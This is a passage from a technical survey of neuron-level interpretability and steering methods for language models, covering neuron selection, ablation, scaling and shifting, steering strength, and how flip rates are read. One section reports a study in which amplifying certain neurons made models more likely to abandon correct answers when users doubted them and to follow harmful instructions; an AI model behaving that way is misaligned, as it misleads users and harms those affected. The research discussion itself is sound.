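Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found the same gap between the information neurons encode and the information the model uses when they studied linguistic features. They also criticized the common practice of using the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking, because a good score may then reflect the quality of the probe more than the quality of the ranking.

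The false-answer neurons show that neurons can predict a model's behavior well without having much effect on it. When Cavus and colleagues set the nine neurons from one TriviaQA run to zero, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, which is more than half of that drop. The nine neurons had some effect beyond that of random neurons, but it was tiny given how well they predicted false answers.

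### Activation and promoted words

Yan and colleagues select neurons partly by the words they promote. (A neuron's activation is written $a_i$ from here on, because $m$ will stand for the margin between two answers.) Multiplying the output vector $v_i$ of MLP neuron $i$ by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the ten highest-scoring tokens form a set $T_{10}(v_i)$. If $Y$ is the set of tokens in the correct answer, the neuron's relevance score is

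$$s_i = |a_i| \cdot \left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{|T_{10}(v_i) \cap Y|}{|Y|}\right)$$

The fraction is the share of the answer's tokens that the neuron promotes, and $\lambda$ sets how much this share counts. Yan and colleagues don't give the value of $\lambda$. In each layer, they take the ten neurons with the highest scores.

The value of $\lambda$ could change which neurons are selected. Suppose the answer to a question is the single token "4". A neuron with activation 3 that doesn't promote "4" scores 3, and a neuron with activation 2 that does promote it scores $2(1+\lambda)$, so the second neuron ranks higher only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

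The formula contains the correct answer, so it only works on questions whose answers are known. It also doesn't distinguish memorization from reasoning. A model that works out "4" step by step needs neurons that promote "4" just as much as a model that recalls it, and turning those neurons down could hurt either one. Any evidence that the selected neurons serve recall has to come from the steering results, particularly the comparison between leaked and fresh questions.

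Using the activation's absolute value is another weakness, because activations in Qwen models can be negative. A neuron with a negative activation pushes the output away from the words in $T_{10}(v_i)$, yet if "4" is one of those words, the neuron still gets the full bonus for promoting it. Scoring neurons by their direct effect on the answer, $a_i\,v_i\cdot(u_{\text{correct}}-u_{\text{wrong}})$, would keep the sign and wouldn't need $\lambda$.

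For neurons that get no bonus, the score is the size of the activation, which is a poor guide to importance. In the experiments on good and bad neurons described below, selecting the most active neurons never moved a model's accuracy in the intended direction by more than 2% of its value. As a check on their selection, Yan and colleagues report that the chosen neurons are most active in layers 19, 21 and 24, roughly where other analyses placed the retrieval of stored answers. But selecting by a score based on activation size will yield highly active neurons wherever it is applied, and layer 18, where scaling later had the largest effect, is not among the three.

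In a more selective version of the intervention, Yan and colleagues replace this score with a probe for leaked questions and select the 50 highest-ranked neurons in layer 19. This ties the selection to leakage but brings back the problems of probes.

### Gradients and measured effects

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a neuron is to change it and watch the output. Let $m$ be the margin between two answers, as in the matched pairs, and suppose the experimenter replaces the activation $a_i$ with some other value $a_i'$. If the change is small, the margin falls by approximately

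$$\Delta m_i \approx (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The estimated drop in the margin $m$ from setting neuron $i$'s activation $a_i$ to zero is $a_i\,\partial m/\partial a_i$. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron at once. Measuring the effects directly takes a separate run for each neuron, or about 530,000 runs per prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The estimate can be badly wrong for large changes in activation. For example, if the margin has levelled off at the neuron's current activation, the gradient is close to zero even if removing the neuron would change the margin a lot.

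A sensible compromise is to narrow the field using the estimate and then measure the neurons that remain. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this on three small models with questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He ranked the neurons by estimated effect, measured the top 300 one at a time, and kept the six with the largest measured effects. He then added the next six by estimated effect, to avoid excluding neurons that look weak alone. Yavuz says this procedure still favours neurons that matter individually and may miss ones that matter only in combination. Earlier work he cites found a related problem, that later parts of a model make up for a removed part, which makes the removed part look less important than it is.

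The choice of $a_i'$ also determines what kind of neuron ranks highest. In another experiment, with questions about capital cities, Yavuz selected neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Their activations were almost the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The model's performance depended on them, but they seem to have carried no information about any particular city. Ranking by the size of the NMD would place these neurons low, because an activation that hardly varies can't have a large NMD. Ranking by correlation would select one only if its small variations happened to follow the behaviour.

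For steering between memorization and generalization, the natural replacement value is the neuron's activation in the other member of the pair. Averaged over pairs, and assuming that the gradient is roughly constant, the estimated effect is then

$$\mathrm{NMD}_j \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}$$

This score combines the difference between the behaviours with the model's sensitivity to it. In the earlier example, suppose the gradient of the margin is 0 for neuron A and 0.1 for neuron B. Shifting B by its NMD moves the margin by about 0.2, while shifting A by its NMD doesn't change it, so B would now rank first. Fu and colleagues already have everything they need to compute this score, and doing so would add one backward pass per prompt.

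Du and colleagues applied gradient estimates to the connections between a model's components instead of to neurons. They looked for the smallest sets of connections that would reproduce 99% of each behaviour, and the set for generalization appeared to be a subset of the set for memorization. If that holds more widely, ranking neurons only by their effect on memorized answers is risky, since the model would also need many of the top neurons to work answers out. Subtracting each neuron's effect on inferred answers would be safer.

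Liu and Lu used an importance score to divide neurons into generalizing and memorizing groups, and treated the low-scoring neurons as the memorizing group. But a low score means only that a neuron contributes little to the rule, so some of these neurons may do nothing at all.

None of this shows how often a selection method finds the right neurons. To test that, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, wrote a new piece of information into a small, chosen set of weights and checked whether each method identified those weights. They also tested the methods on data the models had memorized by themselves. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing those neurons often affected other memorized passages too. The planted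 codes in the addition task would allow a similar test if the experimenter let only a few chosen MLP neurons change while the model learned the codes.

### Supporting and opposing neurons

Most selection methods look only for neurons that help produce a given answer. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, also look for neurons that get in the way. They call the two kinds good and bad, and their method NeuronLLM. It works on multiple-choice questions with four options:

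1. Make three versions of each question with the options in different orders, so that a lucky preference for, say, option B doesn't count as knowledge.
2. For each version, let $F$ be the probability of the correct option among the four options, leaving out the rest of the vocabulary.
3. Score each MLP neuron by integrated gradients. If $\hat a_i$ is the neuron's actual activation, this means averaging the gradient of $F$ at 16 evenly spaced points on the way from zero to $\hat a_i$, and multiplying by $\hat a_i$:

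$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{\hat a_i}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\right|_{a_i = k\hat a_i/16}$$

4. Add up the scores for the three versions. For each question, mark the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons as good and the 5,000 lowest-scoring as bad, and discard any neuron that is good for one question and bad for another.
5. Add up what remains over all the selection questions, and keep the top 100 and the bottom 100.

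The averaging in step 3 addresses the levelling-off problem because it includes gradients at activations where the neuron still affects $F$. The sum approximates the total change in $F$ as the activation goes from zero to its actual value, so a negative score means the neuron lowers the probability of the correct option.

Li and colleagues used just five questions per task to select neurons and another 100, each in three versions, to test them. The tasks were recognizing the type of a name, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and commonsense reasoning. To raise accuracy they doubled the good neurons' activations and set the bad ones to zero, and to lower it they did the reverse. In their main comparison they changed 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03% of the MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the change in accuracy in the intended direction, relative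 to the original accuracy and averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | Goal | 100 good neurons | 100 bad neurons | Best mix of 100 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | lower | 42.1% | 44.6% | 51.4% | 34.6% |
| LLaMA 2-7B | raise | 14.3% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | lower | 46.0% | 28.9% | 54.2% | 23.7% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | raise | 19.3% | 19.3% | 22.8% | 8.5% |
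| LLaMA 2-13B | lower | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.0% | 5.4% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | raise | 7.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% | 6.6% |

On the questions about names, for example, LLaMA 2-7B went from 60% correct to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Steering in the other direction raised its accuracy to about 75%.

The "best mix" column makes the method look better than it is. Li and colleagues tried mixtures in steps of 10%, from all good neurons to all bad ones, and reported the best result for each setting. A mixture chosen this way will nearly always look at least as good as either group alone, whatever the neurons do. With 100 questions, some of the smaller gains could also come from chance, because the column reports the best of eleven results. Comparing 100 good neurons with 100 neurons from an earlier method is fairer. NeuronLLM still does better in every row, though only narrowly when the goal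 is to raise LLaMA 2-13B's accuracy. The bad neurons are also clearly real, since changing them alone has large effects.

Restricting $F$ to the four options appears to matter a lot. An earlier method scored neurons by the probability of the correct answer over the whole vocabulary. When Li and colleagues boosted the neurons it selected on 300 name questions, the probability of the correct option rose by 139% on average, but that of the wrong options also rose, by 106%. When they used NeuronLLM's good and bad neurons together, the probability of the correct option rose by 184% and that of the wrong options fell by 21%.

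"Good" and "bad" describe a neuron's role in one task. Changing 500 commonsense neurons in LLaMA 2-7B raised its commonsense accuracy by 10.7% but lowered its sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. Changing 1,200 sentiment neurons raised sentiment accuracy by 10.7% and lowered commonsense accuracy by 11.8%.

NeuronLLM looks for neurons that matter to getting answers right, by whatever means, and a memorized answer can be right. It would be easy to adapt, however. For Vicky's colour, one could replace the four options with "crimson" and "red". The target then becomes

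$$F = \frac{P(\text{crimson})}{P(\text{crimson})+P(\text{red})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin. A positive score would mark a neuron that supports inference over recall, and a negative score one that supports recall. Unlike the sign of an NMD, this sign would come from the neuron's estimated effect on the answer.

### Separate data for selection and testing

A search over enough neurons will find some that fit the data by chance. If $K$ independent neurons are unrelated to the behaviour, the largest correlation among them over $n$ prompts will be around $\sqrt{2\ln K/n}$, which is about 0.5 for 530,000 neurons and 100 prompts. A correlation that large would look like a real effect, but it would vanish on new prompts. Chance also distorts the results for neurons that do matter, though less severely. The highest-ranked neurons tend to be those whose measured effects were inflated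 by chance, so their effects shrink on new data.

Fu and colleagues have so many pairs that this isn't a serious worry for their ranking. For 25,600 coordinates and 160,000 activations each, the formula gives about 0.01. Their grid search is more of a concern. They tried different shares of coordinates and strengths of shift, but they don't say which prompts they used to compare these settings. If they used the same prompts to report their flip rates, the rates are somewhat too high. A three-way split would fix this, with one set of prompts for ranking the neurons, another for choosing the settings, and a third held out for the final test. Yavuz came close to this by choosing neurons on one wording of each question, freezing the choice, and using other wordings and other questions only for testing.

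Testing the selected neurons on new prompts may not be enough, because prompts from one generator can have a lot in common. All of the addition task's test problems use the same ten number pairs and the same ten codes. Neurons selected on 80,000 pairs of prompts could be specific to those ten codes and still pass a test on thousands of new problems. Selecting the neurons using seven of the codes and testing them on the other three would be better.

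## Intervening: ablating, scaling and shifting

After choosing the neurons, the experimenter changes their activations while the model runs. Suppose an MLP neuron has activation $a_i$ and output vector $v_i$, and the experimenter replaces $a_i$ with another value $a_i'$. The residual stream at that token position then changes by

$$\Delta h = (a_i' - a_i)\,v_i$$

The interventions in this literature differ in how they set $a_i'$. For a hidden-state coordinate, $h_j$ takes the place of $a_i$, and the unit vector $e_j$ takes the place of $v_i$.

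| Intervention | New activation $a_i'$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Does the model need the neuron's output at all? |
| Mean ablation | $\bar a_i$, the average over a reference set of prompts | Does it matter that the activation varies from prompt to prompt? |
| Resampling ablation | $a_i(x')$, with $x'$ a random prompt | Does it matter that the activation comes from this prompt and not some other? |
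| Patching | $a_i(x^*)$, with $x^*$ a prompt the experimenter chose | Does the neuron carry the difference between this prompt and $x^*$? |
| Scaling | $c\,a_i$ | What happens when the neuron's contribution gets weaker or stronger? |
| Shifting | $a_i + \alpha\,\delta_i$ | Does a fixed push on the activation bring out a behaviour? |

### Replacing an activation

We can split a neuron's activation on a prompt $x$ into a constant part $\bar a_i$ and a part $r_i(x)$ that varies with the prompt, so that $a_i(x) = \bar a_i + r_i(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split for attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $r_i$.

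Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. The activations of Yavuz's capital-city neurons were far from zero but hardly varied, so these neurons could look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. A large effect from zero ablation is therefore evidence that the model depends on the neuron's output, but not that the neuron carries information about the prompt.

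Zero may also be a value the neuron rarely takes, so later layers could react to the unusual value itself. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives this problem as a reason to consider using the mean instead. If later layers had no access to the activation, the mean would be the best general estimate of it.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can also give it a value it never normally takes. For example, a neuron with activation 0 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half has a mean of 3. Resampling the activation from another prompt would give either 0 or 6, but the result then depends on the draw, so the experimenter has to average over many draws. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead describes searching for the constant that harms the model's performance least. Any remaining harm is then less likely to come from a badly chosen replacement.

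How much the choice of ablation method matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares how much zero and mean ablation reduce performance on grammar tests. The correlation between the two sets of drops was at least 0.988 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, zero ablation, mean ablation and patching all gave the same broad pattern for the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B.

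The reference set for the mean also matters. In the grammar tests it consisted of grammatical sentences, so each ablated unit took its usual value for a grammatical sentence. For Vicky's colour, one could set the selected coordinates to their average over the generalizing runs. That might push the model toward "crimson", but it would also erase any other information those coordinates carry, possibly including that the story implies crimson and not navy.

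*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual procedure for patching. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a slightly altered one that calls for a different answer, then copies one component's activation from the altered run into the clean run and measures how the output changes. Patching keeps the information in that component that both prompts share. The matched pairs from the colour task suit this method well. An experimenter could copy a coordinate's value from the generalizing member of a pair into the memorizing member and see whether "red" becomes "crimson".

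Yan and colleagues patched between two models instead of two prompts. They copied activations from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Recovery was high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They argue that training had changed the form of the later layers' outputs, so the original model's remaining layers could no longer use them. If so, a patch can fail even when it contains the right information.

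Patching also needs a second run that shows the desired behaviour. An experimenter with matched pairs has one, but an operator handling a new prompt usually doesn't. Scaling and shifting need only numbers that the operator can store in advance.

### Scaling

Scaling multiplies an MLP neuron's activation by a factor $c$, which changes the residual stream by $(c-1)\,a_i v_i$. Zero ablation is the case $c = 0$.

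Suppose a neuron has activation 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit of "red", the memorized answer. The neuron contributes 1.2 in total. Suppose too that "red" leads "crimson" by 0.5, and ignore all other tokens and any reaction from later layers. The probability of "red" is then

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.5 + 1.2(c-1))}}$$

With the neuron unchanged ($c = 1$), the probability is 0.62. Scaling the neuron by 0.2 reduces its contribution to 0.24 and the lead to −0.46, so the probability falls to 0.39 and the answer flips. Scaling it by 3 raises the contribution to 3.6 and the lead to 2.9, so the probability rises to 0.95.

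Yan and colleagues use these two factors, 0.2 and 3, on their selected neurons. The factors change the contribution in opposite directions, the first by 0.96 and the second by 2.4, so if both have effects of similar size, the model is more sensitive to scaling the neuron down than up.

The effect of scaling depends on the neuron's current activation. If the activation is close to zero on a prompt, no reasonable factor will give the neuron much effect. If it is negative, as it can be in Qwen models, a factor of 3 further suppresses the words the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Scaling can strengthen or weaken recall already under way, but it can't start recall through an inactive neuron. It also makes little sense for hidden-state coordinates, whose zero point has no special meaning.

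Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tried a whole range of factors on neurons that predict false answers. They worked with six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and selected the neurons with the kind of L1-penalized classifier that Cavus and colleagues later examined. The selection contained between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. They then varied the factor from 0 to 3 and measured four behaviours that they group together as over-compliance:

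- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers;
- adopting false information from the prompt;
- dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it;
- following harmful instructions.

All four generally became more common as the factor rose. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Raising the factor from 0, which removes the neurons, to 3 therefore adds only about 9 and 7 points, respectively.

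In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the tendency to give in to a doubting user rose with the scaling factor and then fell. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong scaling pushes the model's activations outside their normal range.

They also argue that a neuron's contribution, measured as the length of $a_i v_i$ divided by the length of the block's whole output, grows in proportion to the scaling factor. This is a good approximation for one neuron, because it is such a small part of the output that scaling it barely changes the denominator, but it is not always good for a group. If the selected neurons together made up 10% of the output and pointed the same way as the rest, tripling them would raise their share to $0.3/1.2 = 25\%$, not 30%. Gemma's results also show that behaviour doesn't necessarily change in proportion to the contribution.

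Adopting false information from the prompt resembles the choice in Vicky's puzzle, because the model has to follow either the prompt or its memory. Amplifying these neurons made models follow the prompt more, but also made them more willing to carry out harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying neurons isn't enough for effective control, since an operator also has to keep the model useful.

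### Shifting

Huang and colleagues add a fixed amount to each selected hidden-state coordinate. Their supplement gives the rule as

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\rho_i)\cdot |\mathrm{NMD}_i|$$

where $\rho_i$ is the coordinate's correlation with the target behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They apply this in every layer that contains selected coordinates.

The rule is simpler than it looks. When the target is generalization, $\rho_i = \mathrm{NMD}_i/(2\sigma_i)$, and since $\sigma_i$ is positive, the correlation and the NMD have the same sign. So $\mathrm{sign}(\rho_i)\cdot|\mathrm{NMD}_i|$ is just $\mathrm{NMD}_i$. When the target is memorization, the correlation changes sign and the shift becomes $-\mathrm{NMD}_i$. In each layer, the trimmed steering vector is therefore the ordinary difference between two average activations, with most of its entries set to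 zero. The untrimmed version is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{gen}} - \mu_{\text{mem}}$$

The shift is also closely related to patching. Copying a coordinate's value from the generalizing member of a pair into the memorizing member changes the memorizing value by $h_i^{\text{gen}} - h_i^{\text{mem}}$, and the NMD is the average of this change over all pairs. Shifting with $\alpha = 1$ therefore adds the average change to the coordinate on every prompt. This makes the mean memorizing activation equal to the mean generalizing one without changing the variation around the mean.

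With $\alpha = 5$, the shift goes far past that point. Neuron A in the selection example had an NMD of 0.8 and a within-behaviour spread of 0.3. It would move by 4.0 units, or 13 times its spread, and end up 3.2 units beyond the generalizing average. Neuron B, with an NMD of 2.0 and a spread of 4.0, would move by 10 units, only 2.5 times its spread. Measured in spreads, the shift equals $\alpha$ times the coordinate's standardized difference, so the coordinates ranked highest by standardized difference are also pushed furthest outside their normal range. The earlier inference-time method for truthfulness avoided this by moving every selected attention head by the same number of standard deviations.

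Huang and colleagues chose both settings by grid search, separately for each experiment:

| Model | Task | Share of coordinates | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | Colours | 0.1 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | Addition | 0.1 | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | 0.05 | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Addition | 0.1 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Cipher | 0.1 | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, retrained adapter | Colours | 0.05 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, retrained adapter | Addition | 0.05 | 1 |
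| LLaMA 3.2-3B, neurons from the other task | Colours | 0.05 | 8 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, neurons from the other task | Addition | 0.05 | 1 |

The best shift strength doesn't seem to depend on the task alone. Addition needed a stronger shift than colours in GPT-2, but the reverse was true in LLaMA. Applying the method to a new model will probably require a new search for the best strength.

The paper is ambiguous about topN, the setting for the share of neurons to change. It calls topN a ratio in one place but refers to the "topN% neurons" in another. In GPT-2's addition task there are 13 × 768 = 9,984 coordinates, so 0.1 could mean about a thousand of them or about ten. The main text says that the interventions mostly changed 5% to 10% of the neurons, so 0.1 must mean about a thousand.

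It is less clear where the shift enters the model. Huang and colleagues place it in GPT-2 at the output of a normalization step, LayerNorm-2, which Fu and colleagues describe as coming after the feed-forward block. In the standard GPT-2, LayerNorm-2 comes before that block and feeds only into it. But the collected activations have one more layer than the model does, 25 for GPT-2-medium and 13 for GPT-2. This fits the residual stream, counted once at the start and once after each layer.

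Where the shift is applied affects how strong the intervention is. Shifts to the residual stream add up, because each layer passes its input on. Suppose the same coordinate has an NMD of 0.6 after layer 10 and 0.8 after layer 11, and the experimenter shifts it at both layers with $\alpha = 1$. The NMD at layer 11 already includes most of the NMD from layer 10, but the coordinate has now moved by 1.4 in total, apart from any change in layer 11's own output. With selected coordinates in many layers, even $\alpha = 1$ could overshoot by a lot. Shifts applied at the input to feed-forward blocks would add up only through the blocks' outputs.

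### Why too much breaks the output

Huang and colleagues warn that a small share of coordinates or a small $\alpha$ may change nothing, while large values of either may disrupt the model's normal processing. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why strong steering causes this disruption. It analyses a simplified model in which every concept is a separate group of words, and compares its predictions with the behaviour of eleven real language models.

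The core of the argument needs only the last step of the model. Suppose token $t$ has logit $\ell_t$, and the shift adds $g_t$ to it per unit of $\alpha$. The token's probability is then proportional to $e^{\ell_t + \alpha g_t}$, and

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P_\alpha(t) = g_t - \sum_s P_\alpha(s)\,g_s$$

A token gains probability only while its rate $g_t$ is above the average rate weighted by the current probabilities. As $\alpha$ grows, probability moves to tokens with higher rates, so this average rises. It eventually exceeds the rate of every token except those with the highest rate. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and then fall in probability.

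Suppose the logits of "red", "crimson" and "gold" in Vicky's puzzle are 0.5, 0 and −4, and the shift changes them by −1, 1 and 2 per unit. The shift is an average over stories with many colours, so it could easily raise the logit of "gold" a little by accident.

| $\alpha$ | P(red) | P(crimson) | P(gold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
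| 3 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

As the margin between "crimson" and "red" rises steadily from −0.5 to 9.5, the model's output changes from a memorized answer to the inferred one, and then to an answer that is neither. Tracking only the margin would miss the last change, so it's important to count these "Other" outputs too.

In the simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than words inside it. This leaves a range of strengths at which the target words are ahead and the model hasn't yet collapsed onto a few tokens. The peaks vary by prompt, so a single $\alpha$ will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. They also cite work in which strong steering reduced a model's performance about as much as halving its pretraining compute.

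### Which layers, which tokens and how many neurons

A shift in an early layer passes through many later layers, which can amplify or cancel it. A shift in the last layer acts almost directly on the logits, so its effect is more predictable, but it comes too late to change how the model computes its answer.

Results also vary a lot between nearby layers. Yan and colleagues scaled ten neurons in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that turning them down lowered accuracy on contaminated questions by 3.8%, while turning them up raised it by 4.4%. In layer 25, every scaling factor they tried lowered accuracy. If scaling in either direction lowers accuracy, the layer is a poor place to steer, even if the effects are large.

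Adding more layers can undo the benefit of the good ones. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. For each subject and layer, they multiplied the 100 most active neurons by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2. They tried each of the 36 layers alone and found that 21 of them raised accuracy on a validation set. The best, layer 18, raised it by 1.17 percentage points. On separate test questions:

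| Layers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.56% |
| The 21 that helped in validation | 32.92% |
| All 36 | 29.41% |

The 21 layers together gained only 1.36 points, hardly more than the best single layer gained on the validation set. So the gains from individual layers don't add up, and some were probably due to chance.

The choice of token positions gets less attention than the choice of layers. Huang and colleagues measure the NMD at the last token of the prompt, but they don't specify whether they shift only that position or all positions, or whether they keep shifting while the model writes. When the answer is a single-token colour, continuing would make no difference. In the addition task, GPT-2 writes out its calculation step by step, and a shift that helps it start may interfere once it is adding digits. Yan and colleagues scale their neurons at every step of generation. *Optimal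 ablation for interpretability* describes ablating every position except the first, where the activation is the same for all prompts.

The right number of neurons depends on how much harm to the model one is willing to accept. Gao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a small set may miss part of the signal and a large one may include neurons the model needs for ordinary language. They chose the size that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia questions with the selected neurons turned down. Choosing the size by flip rate alone would favour larger selections even when they damage other abilities.

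### A different strength for each prompt

All the settings so far are the same for every prompt, but the neurons that matter may differ between prompts. Li and Subramani chose the 10% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects on each example of a task. Neurons chosen for at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of an example's selection. A fixed list will therefore miss most of the neurons involved in any particular answer.

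Pan and colleagues came to a similar view from their test with fixed factors, where results differed widely by subject. Accuracy rose by 5.29 points in chemistry and fell by 4.95 in philosophy. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the drop in philosophy is consistent with a fall from 34 to 29 correct answers out of 101.

Their method, Q-NeuS, replaces the fixed factors with a small trained network. In each layer, it reads the activations of all the MLP neurons at the end of the prompt and produces a number $g_i$ for each neuron. The neuron's factor is then

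$$c_i = 1 + \beta\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(g_i)$$

where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The largest possible factor is 1.7, so $\beta$ is 0.7, and a neuron with $g_i = 0$ gets a factor of 1.35. The main model's weights stay fixed.

Pan and colleagues train the network by trial and error on questions with known answers:

1. For each subject and layer, list the neurons whose average activation is above 0.1.
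2. For each training question, make four attempts. In each attempt, apply the network's factors to a random 60% of the listed neurons.
3. Score each attempt by whether the answer is right and by how far the right answer is ahead of its nearest rival, minus a small penalty for factors far from 1.
4. Adjust the network to favour the attempts that scored better than the others on the same question.

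Once trained, the network doesn't need information about a question's subject. Pan and colleagues trained and tested it separately on three benchmarks with seven models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy rose in all 21 cases. On MMLU-Pro, the gains ranged from 1.07 points for Qwen3-4B to 6.94 for Qwen2.5-3B. With Qwen3-8B, which answered 44.2% of questions correctly without intervention, fixed factors added 0.45 points and Q-NeuS added 4.33.

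This difference could come from adjusting the strength for each prompt or from training the factors, because the comparison changes both at once. Pan and colleagues picked the fixed factors by hand, whereas the network learned its factors from thousands of correct answers. Testing a trained set of factors that stayed the same for every prompt would separate the two explanations. Their ablation studies vary the scoring and the share of neurons sampled, but they don't include this test.

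Q-NeuS also only loosely counts as steering without retraining, because it trains an added network. For Qwen2.5-3B, this network has 45 million weights, 1.46% as many as the model itself, which makes it a kind of adapter. A LoRA adapter that Pan and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B by a similar trial-and-error method gained 4.13 points, nearly as much as Q-NeuS.

Q-NeuS has two further limitations for choosing between memorization and generalization. Like NeuronLLM, it is designed to produce right answers, whether they come from memory or from reasoning. Its factors also never fall below 1, so it can only amplify neurons. One could adapt it by training on prompts like Vicky's, where memory and reasoning give different answers, and by using a factor such as $c_i = 2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(g_i)$, which ranges from 0 to 2.

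## Measuring the effect in models trained to show both behaviours

Huang and colleagues ran each model on test prompts and recorded whether its unsteered answer was the memorized or the inferred one. They then shifted the selected coordinates toward the opposite behaviour and checked the new outputs. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose output changed to the target answer. Outputs that matched neither answer count as "Other".

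| Model | Task | Direction | Flipped | Unchanged | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | Colours | memorized → inferred | 83.7% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2-medium | Colours | inferred → memorized | 35.8% | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-2 | Addition | memorized → inferred | 70.3% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 | Addition | inferred → memorized | 67.6% | 14.7% | 17.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | memorized → inferred | 65.9% | 19.5% | 14.6% |
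| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | inferred → memorized | 50.9% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Addition | memorized → inferred | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Addition | inferred → memorized | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

In every row, more prompts flipped than kept their original answer, though the margin was only two percentage points for GPT-2-medium's shift toward memory. In each pair of rows, the flip rate was higher for the shift toward the inferred answer.

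### Reading a flip rate

The flip rate is measured only on prompts where the unsteered model showed the opposite behaviour. Without steering, GPT-2-medium memorized 28% of its colour answers and inferred 55%, so flipping 83.7% of the memorized ones changes about 23% of all answers. If the answers that were already inferred stayed that way, steering every prompt toward inference would raise the share of inferred answers to about 78%. Huang and colleagues don't test this, because they steer each group only toward the opposite behaviour.

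The rate also depends on the prompts' margins. A rate of 70% could come from a strong shift on prompts with large margins or a weak shift on prompts with small ones, and we can't tell which from the table.

The "Other" column shows how much of the change is damage. When Huang and colleagues steered GPT-2-medium toward memory, it stopped giving the inferred colour on 66.2% of prompts, but only 35.8% of its outputs were memorized colours. The other 30.4% were neither, and an experimenter who measured only how often the inferred answer disappeared would have counted them as successes.

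Some of the 35.8% of outputs that match a stored colour may be lucky guesses. If each name has five stored colours out of 24, a model that picks a colour at random will pick a stored one 5 times in 24, the inferred one once, and neither 18 times. If the model picked at random on 41% of prompts, that would account for all the "Other" outputs and about 8 percentage points of the memorized ones. About 27% of outputs would then come from real recall.

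In the addition task, "Other" could cover different failures. If the model answers with the code for a different pair of numbers, the shift has switched it to recall, but it has recalled the wrong code. If it writes out a calculation and gets the sum wrong, the shift has only disrupted its arithmetic. Separating these cases would show whether steering toward memory fails to switch the behaviour or switches it but retrieves the wrong answer.

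### How many test prompts?

Huang and colleagues report how many pairs of prompts they used to find the neurons, but neither the 2024 version nor the published one gives the number of prompts they then steered.

The totals can be guessed from the percentages. For LLaMA's colour task, 65.9%, 19.5% and 14.6% match 27, 8 and 6 out of 41, and no smaller total gives all three figures. The table below gives the smallest total that fits each row. Its last column is the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate if that is the true total.

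| Model | Task | Direction | Smallest total that fits | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | Colours | memorized → inferred | 227 | 83.7% | 78–88% |
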